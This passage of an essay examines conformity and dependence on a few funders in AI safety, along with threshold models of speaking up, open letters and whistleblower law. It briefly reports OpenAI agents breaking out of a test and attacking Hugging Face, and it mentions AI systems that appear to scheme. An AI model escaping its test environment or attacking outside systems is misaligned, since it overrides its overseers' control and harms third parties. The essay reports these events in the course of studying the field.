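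The failure to foresee the collapse of FTX is some reason to doubt these groups' judgment about risk. The economist Tyler Cowen remarked that hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, and he doubted that such people could predict risks to humanity. But professional investors had put about $1.8 billion into FTX and also missed the fraud, so the mistake was not unique to effective altruists. Forecasting technology also takes different skills from spotting a dishonest friend.

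Even a good record would not show that members reach their views independently. In the cascade model, people who ignore their own evidence and copy the group are still right five times in seven. Ruth would learn more from a long series of forecasts her ten colleagues made before hearing one another's answers. If they had often disagreed at first and their average had still been accurate, she would have a much better reason to move towards 30 per cent.

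## Dependence on a few funders

A researcher who disagrees with her colleagues can look for another employer, but in AI safety the same foundation may fund both. In 2025 Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until that November) gave more to the field than all the other main philanthropic funders combined. People can adapt to such a funder's opinions without being asked.

Suppose Ruth wants to find out whether AI systems that appear to scheme are only imitating stories in their training data. The only foundation she knows of that might fund the work has often warned about scheming. She guesses that it would rather not fund a study that might suggest the danger is overstated, so she proposes a better way to detect scheming instead. The foundation approves this and never hears about her original idea. This is anticipatory self-censorship, which means dropping or reshaping an idea because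 of what one expects a funder to think. Ruth may have guessed wrong, since the foundation might have welcomed evidence that its fears were exaggerated.

Self-censorship of this kind leaves nothing in a funder's records, so the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He runs a firm that advises large donors, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. Asking this can also be reasonable, because a charity needs to know whether its main funder will pay next year's salaries. It becomes self-censorship when staff drop a plan they believe is better.

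The people who assess proposals often belong to the same circle as the applicants. In July 2026, Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a scheme for distributing several donors' money. It had named fifteen evaluators by November, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). They include Habryka, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, asked nine organisations in 2026 for their opinions on disputed grants. One of them was FAR.AI, a research group that lists SFF among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

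SFF's organisers say this panel has no decision-making power, and most experts in a small field know others in it. But an applicant who has publicly criticised a panel member may expect a cold reception, even if that member would have treated her fairly.

Donors also take a grant as a sign that a project is respectable. Checking a project takes time, so a small foundation may sensibly give to one that Coefficient Giving has already chosen. Lewars says smaller organisations usually follow the dominant ones' assessments. If three small foundations follow Coefficient Giving in this way, the project has four funders, but only one has examined it.

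### Honest doubts and fear of embarrassment

A foundation might reject Ruth's study because it thinks the study would fail, or because it fears that newspapers would mock the foundation. One way to tell is to ask whether it would fund the study if nobody could trace the grant. If so, it is rejecting the study to protect its reputation.

Concern for reputation isn't always selfish. If a $100,000 grant to Ruth would lead another donor to withdraw $2 million from AI safety, a foundation could reject her study for the sake of everyone else in the field. But Ruth would learn only that the foundation had said no, and she might conclude that her idea was bad.

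Funders who worry about AI can also penalise people for sounding too alarmed. According to Manifund, the company that runs SFF's grant rounds doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". In October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, which it said were contrary to its values. Even if the statements were as bad as SFF thought, researchers who want to write angrily about AI companies now have to guess how much anger funders will accept.

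### Three funders instead of one

Having several funders helps only if they judge proposals independently. Suppose each funder rejects half of all good proposals and accepts 10 per cent of bad ones. Three independent funders will all reject a good proposal 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5³), and at least one of them will fund a bad proposal 27.1 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³).

| | One funder | Three who copy each other | Three independent funders |
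|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals that nobody funds | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Bad proposals that somebody funds | 10% | 10% | 27.1% |

The harm from having more funders depends on how many proposals are bad. If 40 of 200 proposals are good, a single funder will support 20 good projects and 16 bad ones. Three independent funders will support 35 good projects and about 43 bad ones, so most of what they fund will be bad. The two extra funders therefore add 15 good projects and about 27 bad ones. This is worthwhile if a good project does more than about 1.8 times as much good as a bad one does harm, counting the wasted money as part of the harm.

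In many fields a bad project only wastes money, but researchers on a bad AI safety project might also publish a technique that makes dangerous systems easier to build. Lewars takes this objection seriously and calls it a version of the "unilateralist's curse", in which several people can each act alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

He replies that AI safety would gain only a handful of large, professional funders, probably fewer than fifteen, and that they could compare notes. But with the error rates above, fifteen independent funders would between them support 79 per cent of bad proposals. Comparing notes would reduce this figure but also encourage funders to copy one another, and if they all did, they would again miss half of the good proposals.

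The calculation leaves out proposals that people never write. If every applicant tries to please the largest funder, the other two funders will see only ideas that applicants thought the largest one would like.

### How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

Open Philanthropy came to prioritise AI risk largely because one of its founders, Holden Karnofsky, changed his mind about what experts' silence meant. In 2007, Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and met people who were worried about advanced AI. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls that he found the subject fascinating but felt unqualified to judge it. He was influenced most by how few people with relevant expertise endorsed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. Many others he spoke to thought its views were silly.

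Karnofsky assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to state them. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI that included his best guess at the main counterargument. He thought future AI might work as a "tool" that gives people information, rather than as an "agent" that pursues goals by itself.

The following year he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues either took no interest in the danger or avoided the subject "for fear of appearing unserious to others", and did not necessarily have reasons to dismiss it. If so, he had been wrong to treat their silence as evidence about whether the danger was real, because researchers might keep quiet just to protect their reputations.

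Karnofsky had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before its release in 2014 and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, so he would have expected AI researchers to ignore it or attack it. Instead it received a great deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the criticisms he saw unconvincing, and none of the AI researchers used his own argument about tools. Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

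He then waited for the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. The open letter that followed was too broad for him to regard it as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, but reports from the meeting helped convince him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. In 2016 he argued that AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

Karnofsky expected people to suspect that his friends had influenced him. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, a colleague at Open Philanthropy who had closer ties to effective altruists than he did. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a part, though "a relatively minor one". He said he had little social contact with other effective altruists but a fair amount of professional contact.

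His personal contacts probably mattered more than this suggests, because much of his evidence came through them. He learned what AI researchers thought about the danger, and why they avoided discussing it, partly from friends who described their own colleagues. People who befriend a philanthropist interested in AI risk may not have typical colleagues. He also wrote that as his opinion of effective altruists improved, he became more inclined to believe they had thought their arguments through. This is a form of deference, though he had also read the arguments himself.

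In his favour, he had criticised MIRI at length in public, so changing his mind meant admitting a mistake. He also gave reasons that others could check, such as the reception of Bostrom's book and the progress of machine learning. However, the lack of good counterarguments shows only that experts had not refuted the case for concern, which many of them had never examined.

His change of mind had large consequences because Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few people a major say over its grants. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. By 2025, grants from Coefficient Giving's two funds for AI and other catastrophic risks came to about 45 times that amount.

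### The areas that Good Ventures left

Funding still depended heavily on a few people's opinions after Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024. Open Philanthropy's main donor was Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That June, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several small areas, which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking. Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision. Good Ventures said it had stretched itself too thin and that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the work.

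Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, gave one example of work that Good Ventures wouldn't support: research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Readers added wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, apologised on its behalf to the affected organisations and called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk".

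In the comments, Habryka objected that Good Ventures was doing something closer to blacklisting particular methods, associations and conclusions. His own organisation worked on AI safety but could no longer get grants from Open Philanthropy, apparently because of its ties to the rationalist community. He argued that funders should judge people by their effect on AI risk, and that anyone who thinks carefully about such a complicated subject will sometimes reach conclusions that other people find shameful.

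Moskovitz replied that he couldn't escape responsibility for what grantees did, "reputationally or otherwise", and would rather leave some good undone than remain responsible for the rationalist community. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because controversial grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence. For example, people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but in 2019 he had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Boudin.

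He had other reasons for some of the cuts. After years of thinking about insect welfare, he still wasn't convinced that money should go to insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs. He left these areas partly out of doubt and partly to avoid trouble, so someone who lost a grant could not easily tell which reason had mattered in her case.

One reader pointed out that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping. This weakens the case that the cuts would protect the movement's reputation, though the areas it dropped might have caused trouble later. Another reader defended having one cautious funder, arguing that a movement with many donors can't stop any of them from paying for something embarrassing.

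Moskovitz also accepted Habryka's account of the mood among Open Philanthropy's staff, and said that his decisions had evidently had an unintended chilling effect. But he declined to explain particular ones, because every explanation gave critics more to attack. He chose "to be less legible instead", which may spare a donor some arguments but leaves applicants to guess more.

Other funders replaced part of the lost money. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Good Ventures had supported much of the work of Rethink Priorities, a research group. The Navigation Fund agreed to support the group's research on insect welfare until the end of 2026, but Rethink Priorities' other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

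In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund research on digital minds again, and to consider more right-of-centre work on AI policy case by case. Berger said this wasn't a huge change, because Open Philanthropy could by then send many such projects to other donors. Moskovitz has since become one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new scheme. He is paying for projects that evaluators outside his foundation recommend, so his money may reach people Good Ventures would not have chosen.

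### Where the money comes from now

Manifund, itself a small funder, compiles estimates of what the main philanthropic funders give to AI safety. These are the seven largest by expected giving in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mostly its own research, with some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No way to apply |
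| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Mostly its own research |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Mostly its own research |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Accepts no unsolicited requests |
| SFF | $35m | $64m | Open applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Open applications |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the total from all funders on Manifund's list, including the smaller ones, in 2025 and should supply about 54 per cent in 2026. These shares are rough because funders give to one another, so some money is counted twice, and because the $1 billion covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. The 2025 figure includes a general fund for catastrophic risks, without which the share would be about 67 per cent. It leaves out some AI grants that Coefficient Giving didn't list in its public database.

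Lewars wrote that Coefficient Giving almost always gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as any other funder. In 2025 it gave at least ten times as much as every other funder with a figure on Manifund's list except Longview. In 2026 it will probably give only about four times as much as the OpenAI Foundation and five times as much as Longview.

More than 90% of the money these seven funders expect to give in 2026 will come from those that mostly look for projects themselves. A researcher who wants some of it has to get their attention, which is easier if she already knows people they trust. She also has more reason to consider how her public statements will sound to them.

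The number of donors can be a misleading guide to how many people judge grants independently. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. If those donors follow its advice, the same people are still deciding what to fund. SFF's main 2026 round, by contrast, had only two donors, Tallinn ($34.1 million) and Moskovitz ($29 million), but twelve people made the recommendations, and about forty others can each approve smaller grants from their own budget.

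The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that every large funder except the OpenAI Foundation had worked on AI safety for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from donors new to the subject.

That may change if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Berger expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Most of this would presumably go to other causes. TNW warns that if AI companies lost value, the budget for scrutinising them would shrink too. Applicants will also know that a donor whose fortune consists of AI shares has a financial reason to dislike a campaign to stop AI development.

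The OpenAI Foundation has this problem most directly, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, which some of its grantees might criticise. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it had not published a list of them. Astralis avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies, but in October 2026 it said it would by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, because it wants to be able to fund work on AI policy without gaining or losing from the result.

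Public funding can also be subject to company influence. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies. Nobody has published how much each of them gave. The government's involvement may protect researchers from any one donor, but an applicant might still hesitate to propose a study that would embarrass the companies.

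Berger argues that philanthropy is well placed to pay for safeguards because governments move slowly and AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. His best example is Redwood Research, which received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving and helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR. Redwood could do this without depending on OpenAI for income, but it depends heavily on Coefficient Giving.

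### Opinions or only topics

Funding clearly changes what people work on, since a laboratory can't hire students without money. There is much less evidence that it changes what they believe. AE Studio found a mismatch between funding and effective altruists' own opinions, which suggests that money may change what members think others believe without changing many of their private views.

One commenter on Berger's post described a more direct effect. The commenter said some people treated Open Philanthropy's budget as a research finding and assumed they would divide their own money or time the same way if they studied the question. This is informational influence, but the budget is weaker evidence than it looks if it also depends on what a donor finds embarrassing or tiring to defend. The commenter wanted Open Philanthropy to remind readers that its priorities partly reflected the private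 opinions of its donors and executives.

Funders can reply that they choose people who already agree with them, which would make grantees' opinions resemble their own without changing anyone's mind. Coefficient Giving can add that it has paid for essays attacking its own views on AI. Funders can also say that refusing a grant doesn't silence anybody. Moskovitz told the rationalists that if they wanted complete freedom in how they spent money, they should find donors who shared their outlook. This is a fair reply where such donors exist, but when one funder supplies most of the money, a researcher it turns down may have to leave the field.

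Researchers could test whether grants change beliefs by asking applicants for anonymous forecasts before a funding round and again a year later, then comparing those who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If only the winners moved towards the funder's view, the grants probably changed their minds. But the grants might have done this by giving winners time to read or introducing them to new colleagues, rather than by making them want to please the funder. A single round would also provide few near misses, since even SFF's main 2026 round recommended only 115 grants.

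The changes at Good Ventures offer another chance to test whether funding affects researchers' opinions or only their choice of topic. Between June 2024 and October 2025 it refused to fund research on digital minds, then became willing to do so again. Someone could ask the affected researchers how important they thought the subject was at each stage, and compare their answers with what they published or said at the time. If most switched topics but still thought the subject mattered, the funding changed their work but not their opinions.

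## Proposals that make concern safer to voice

Many people who keep a worry to themselves would voice it if enough others did so first. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of how such people affect one another. Each person in the model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts whatever the others do, and someone with a threshold of 30 waits until 30 others have acted.

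Suppose a hundred researchers are deciding whether to say publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Each will speak once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one researcher at each. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with a threshold of 1, then the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all hundred have spoken. If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first researcher would speak and nobody would join her, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people.

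The two groups are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51. But a journalist would report widespread dissent in the first and one eccentric in the second. So the number of people who speak up can be a very poor guide to how many are nearly ready to.

In the second group, one more unprompted speaker would be enough to get everyone to speak. The two speakers would bring in both people with thresholds of 2, those four would bring in the people with thresholds of 3 and 4, and so on. Early speakers matter less when thresholds are bunched together. If everyone else in a department is waiting for ten people to speak, nine speakers will not bring in anyone else.

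Simultaneous signing avoids this problem. An organiser collects names privately and publishes them together, so nobody has to go first. A conditional pledge also lets each person say how many others must sign with her. If F(n) is the number of people who need fewer than n others, the organiser can publish a list of n names whenever F(n) is at least n. In the group where only one person spoke, F(2) is 1, so speaking in turn stops after the first person. But F(100) is 100, because nobody needs more than 99 others, so the organiser of a conditional pledge can publish all hundred names.

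The organiser has to be trustworthy, since a leaked list of conditional signatures would expose people who had agreed to sign only if others did. The simple model also gives everyone equal weight, but Ruth probably cares more about her two senior colleagues than about fifty strangers. The method works equally well for true and false beliefs. It could help ten employees of a safety organisation admit that they think their director exaggerates the danger, or it could spread a groundless panic.

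### Grace's remedies

Katja Grace ended her essay on fire alarms with sixteen suggestions for making people less inhibited by those around them. She began with having someone go first and take the social consequences. Grace thought this person need not do anything dramatic, since someone who is always slightly more worried than her colleagues makes it easier for them to worry too. She guessed that the step from nobody to one person often matters most. In Granovetter's model, the effect of that step depends on how many people have a threshold of 1, but Asch's results with a single ally give her guess some support.

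A visibly worried person mainly reduces normative influence, because colleagues who agree with her are no longer alone. Grace suspected that once several people have left a smoky building, those outside form a second group, and people who like to conform can choose which group to follow. Members of each group then support one another and care less about ridicule from the other group. Grace listed this polarisation as a possible remedy, but worried that it would make it harder for everyone to agree in the end.

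Small-group discussion addresses pluralistic ignorance. Grace imagined replacing one auditorium with a hundred rooms of five people. Suppose one person in twenty will raise a worry unprompted, and everyone else will join in once a fifth of the room has spoken. In a hall of 500, about 25 people speak, which is 5 per cent, so nobody joins them. In a room of five, one speaker is a fifth of the room, so everyone else joins in. About 23 of the hundred rooms will have an unprompted speaker (1 − 0.95⁵ is 22.6 per cent), so about 113 people will speak in all.

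If the worry is mistaken, though, the organisers have raised the number of false alarms from 25 to 113. Small rooms are safer when people explain their reasons and report back to the others. Grace also suggested that organisers who expect people to find dissent hard should have them talk to one person first, then to a small group. She noted that this may help only those who have managed to hold a view different from the one they are most comfortable expressing. It would help Ruth, but not someone who has never let herself consider the question.

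Another remedy is for people removed from the immediate situation to set cautious policies in advance, as they do for fire alarms. Grace suggested that an AI company could appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, who would oversee a safety analysis of each project and could halt the project. The warden has less reason to fear looking alarmed, because raising the alarm is her job. Appointing her also reduces diffusion of responsibility, because her colleagues know who is responsible.

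Executives can overrule or replace a warden they employ. Outside evaluators who work inside a company may be more independent, but they still need the company's permission to be there. OpenAI has agreed to admit at least some, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026).

Grace's last main remedy is for people to declare beforehand what would make them act. They can then notice if they later change that trigger because acting has become awkward. Suppose Ruth had written in 2024 that she would move half her group to safety research if AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a real company. In July 2026 she would have had to keep her promise or explain why not. Even if she had a good reason for not acting, she couldn't have pretended that she had always expected the event. A doubter in a safety organisation could likewise declare what would make her less worried.

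Grace also wanted shared triggers, with measurable benchmarks and precautions that people had agreed on before anyone had a reason to dispute them. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on the perplexity of its models over time and proposed that the industry use them to help pace development, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower perplexity means a better model. It could be a useful gauge, but companies would also have to agree on what level should trigger action and what that action would be.

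### Speaking plainly to officials

Some worried people may overestimate how much speaking up will hurt them. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people should say what they actually believe about the danger, especially if they work in AI policy. He reasoned that listeners pick up on embarrassment, so they will treat a fear as shameful if the speaker does, and are more likely to consider it if she acts as though it is sensible.

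Soares described a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. Their boldest warning was that AI might help Iran develop nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, including superintelligent AI wiping out humanity, which he said could start within three years. He was already worried, so this isn't a case of plain speaking changing an official's mind. But the guests had badly misjudged what he was ready to hear, and he might have taken their caution as a sign that experts were less worried than he was.

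Soares's other evidence was the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to comment on it before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledged that few of the famous people they cold-emailed had replied, and that most elected officials and people working in AI had declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in public. They may have been waiting for others to go first, or just being polite to an author.

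The main objection is that blunt speakers can lose influence. An adviser who tells a senator that AI will probably kill everyone may not get a second meeting, and then can't help improve a bill on testing AI models. This disagreement came up over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had urged its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand stronger rules. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that this advice was wrong, because even the mild version had been slightly too controversial.

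Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed out that prominent Republicans were attacking AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, and he took this as a sign that they had never understood it as a response to a threat of extinction. He thought people were right to be suspicious when someone claimed that everyone might die and then asked for annual reports. He admitted that the episode could not settle the argument, since he and his friend had each found support in it. His friend was later surprised by how many people endorsed the book, but said that plain speaking might work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023.

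Several readers agreed with part of the advice. One wrote that a speaker who does not believe everyone will die can say just as confidently that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. Another warned that treating a belief as obvious may make listeners who have never considered it feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid. Soares replied that he was asking people to name their real concern, not to be rude or feign certainty.

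On this reading, Ruth should tell an official that she thinks the chance of a permanent loss of control is about one in twenty. That would sound alarmist at her university and complacent at MIRI. Plain speaking helps most if everyone gives their real estimate, including people whose estimate is low.

Voicing concern can also damage a person's reputation later. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz warned that if AI does not transform the world in 2027, some people will call everyone who thought it might "discredited". He thought some were already preparing to do this, partly to deter others from giving warnings. A forecaster who gave a probability should lose little credibility after a quiet year. Suppose a listener equally trusts two forecasters, one who gives a 20 per cent chance of upheaval within a year and another who gives 1 per cent. If nothing happens, the odds favour the second by 99 to 80, so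 the listener should put 55 per cent of his trust in her and 45 per cent in the first. Forecasters who said that upheaval was certain would deserve to lose far more credibility.

### Three joint statements

A joint statement lets many people take the risk of speaking out together. Three such statements were attempts to make concern about AI easier to express, and their requests were very different.

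| | Sentence on extinction (May 2023) | "Right to Warn" (June 2024) | "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Let employees criticise AI companies over risks | Develop ways to slow AI development |
| Addressed to | Everyone | AI companies | The US government |
| Signatories at launch | More than 350 | 13 | 1,134 |
| Anonymous signatories | None | 6 | 267 |
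| Heads of AI companies | Several signed | None signed | At least one signed |

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the single-sentence statement in 2023. The Center said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. Because Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement, a student who mentioned extinction could now point to famous people who had said the same, and a colleague could not call her a crank for it without implying that they were cranks too.

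The sentence contained no specific request, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech that September. But the companies whose leaders had signed it kept building more capable models, and nothing in it committed them to stop.

In the "Right to Warn" letter, published a few weeks after the revelations about OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies argued that, without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. The Hill reported that they asked the companies not to forbid criticism over risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and for protection from retaliation if they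 went public after other methods had failed.

The letter's thirteen signatories were too few to give one another much protection. All four who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of an AI company who signed by name. Anonymity protected the others but made the letter less useful to colleagues, who couldn't tell whom to approach. OpenAI had already released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, so the letter did not cause that change. It did give legislators a specific list of protections to consider.

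Two years later, far more people were willing to sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that progress deliberately. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed because it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

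On launch day, 867 people signed by name and 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by a programmer, akrolsmir (2026). The named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, who had both signed "Right to Warn", signed again.

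The difference from 2024 probably had more to do with the request than with the numbers. The earlier letter accused the signatories' employers of silencing them, while this one had their employers' support. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An engineer who signs a statement her chief scientist has also signed takes little risk at work, so the letter is weak evidence that employees of AI companies can safely oppose their managers.

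Even so, almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous. They may have feared that a lower-level manager or a future employer would disapprove, or they may just have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers online.

The signatories were still a small minority. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Mowshowitz quoted a rough count that put them at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn, so they included people who do no research. A week later the total had grown by only about 15 per cent, to the figure of more than 1,300 that the congressman Josh Gottheimer gave in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026). It should have grown faster if many of the others had been waiting only for more colleagues to sign, because more than a thousand signatures had already been published.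 Most of the rest may have disagreed, been indifferent or too busy, or been waiting for a particular person to sign.

Soares thought the statement was "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. Mowshowitz reports that Soares objected to its opening line, that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, Soares argued, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising its effect on commuting. He also disliked the phrase "address emerging risks", because he suspected that readers would think of AI models hacking companies, while many signatories meant machines that replace humanity. He would have asked for "the option to stop" before automated research got out of control.

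Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's wording but thought that many people would not have signed the letter if it had said "stop." The word "pace" let people sign even if they only wanted to prepare for a slowdown that might never be necessary. A more demanding letter can attract more signatories, though different people will sign it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. More than 50,000 people signed its letter, according to the Center for AI Safety, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

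Ambiguous wording makes it hard to know what a signature means. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed "Pacing the Frontier" under his own name in July, and about six weeks later he resigned and warned of extinction. He may have been that worried all along and able to say only part of it by signing the letter, or he may have become more worried in August, when investigators published their reports on the attack on Hugging Face.

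The companies face the same problem as Granovetter's researchers. Suppose each of three companies would slow down if the other two did. Each has a threshold of 2, so none will move first, but a conditional pledge would satisfy all three. Unlike a signatory, a company could break its pledge in secret, which is why the statement called for technical tools as well as an agreement. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #188* that the September 2026 White House accord on AI safety gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards. Without that permission, they might have feared prosecution for acting as a cartel.

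Politicians also became more outspoken. On 4 September, the politicians who led the writing of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing development, which they said was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The New York State Assembly (2026) published their letter. By late November, Mowshowitz was reporting on senators who wanted action and on a second essay by Amodei, which set out five things AI legislation should include.

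Mowshowitz calls this a "preference cascade", in which people reveal opinions they used to hide when they see others doing the same. He may be right about some of them. One of his readers, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that public letters from credible people give officials cover to act. But the lawmakers' letter also cited the alarming behaviour of recent AI models, so the lawmakers may have been responding to the evidence. Another reader doubted that the statement would change American policy. He argued that open letters work when employees put pressure on their own managers, and that the physicists who built nuclear weapons had little influence when they later campaigned against the weapons.

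### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Someone who finds a specific danger may have to report it alone, and legal protection then matters more than having others speak up too. Older whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal. The "Right to Warn" signatories complained that this left out many of the risks they worried about, because those risks were not yet regulated.

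California has partly filled the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars AI developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

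These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would probably qualify, but an engineer who finds the same problem while training the models might not. The law protects reports to officials and managers, but not an interview with a newspaper. It also offers little protection to someone like Coxon, who complained that the whole industry is heading for disaster, because she would have no specific danger to report.

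US Senator Chuck Grassley and several colleagues from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff and contractors nationwide and stop companies from using contracts to remove those protections. Congress does not appear to have passed it. The European Union set 2 August 2026 as the date its general whistleblower rules would begin to cover breaches of its AI Act, and it has opened a channel for reports to its AI Office.

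The law can help someone who loses her job or equity for making a report, but it can't stop colleagues from excluding her socially, and other companies can still turn her down without giving a reason. Legal protection would change almost nothing for Ruth, who has no secret to reveal and is only afraid of looking foolish.

### Making AGI research shameful

Others have proposed directing social pressure at the people building AGI. In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that the public would come to see AI research as evil, and that this backlash could slow the research more than even strict regulation. He took no position at first on whether the backlash would be good, but he was more favourable in the discussion that followed, where he said the challenge would be to create enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades without anyone getting hurt.

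Miller expected stigma to deprive AI companies of staff, investment and services. Researchers would leave because their friends and families were ashamed of them. He thought they would be especially vulnerable to stigma because they were used to admiration. Investors would sell to protect their reputations, and landlords, lawyers and banks would refuse to do business with the companies. Governments would then find it easier to pass laws, as they did when they banned chemical weapons after the First World War, and ordinary people would report anyone who broke those laws.

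The argument is somewhat persuasive. People do choose careers partly for prestige, and a company that has to pay far more to recruit will have less money for computers. Stigma can also begin without an agreement between governments. But as Miller recognised, it would have to be strong in both the United States and China, or it might only move the work from one country to the other.

Stigma would also first affect the wrong people, those already worried about the danger. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 40 are worried. If public disgust drives out half of the worried ones and a tenth of the others, 26 people leave, and the worried share of those who remain falls from 40 to 27 per cent. Miller himself observed that people in controversial fields tend not to mind much what others think.

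The departures could also silence those who stay. In Granovetter's first group, all hundred people speak because one of them has a threshold of 0. If she resigns in shame, the person with a threshold of 1 has nobody to follow, so none of the other 99 speak.

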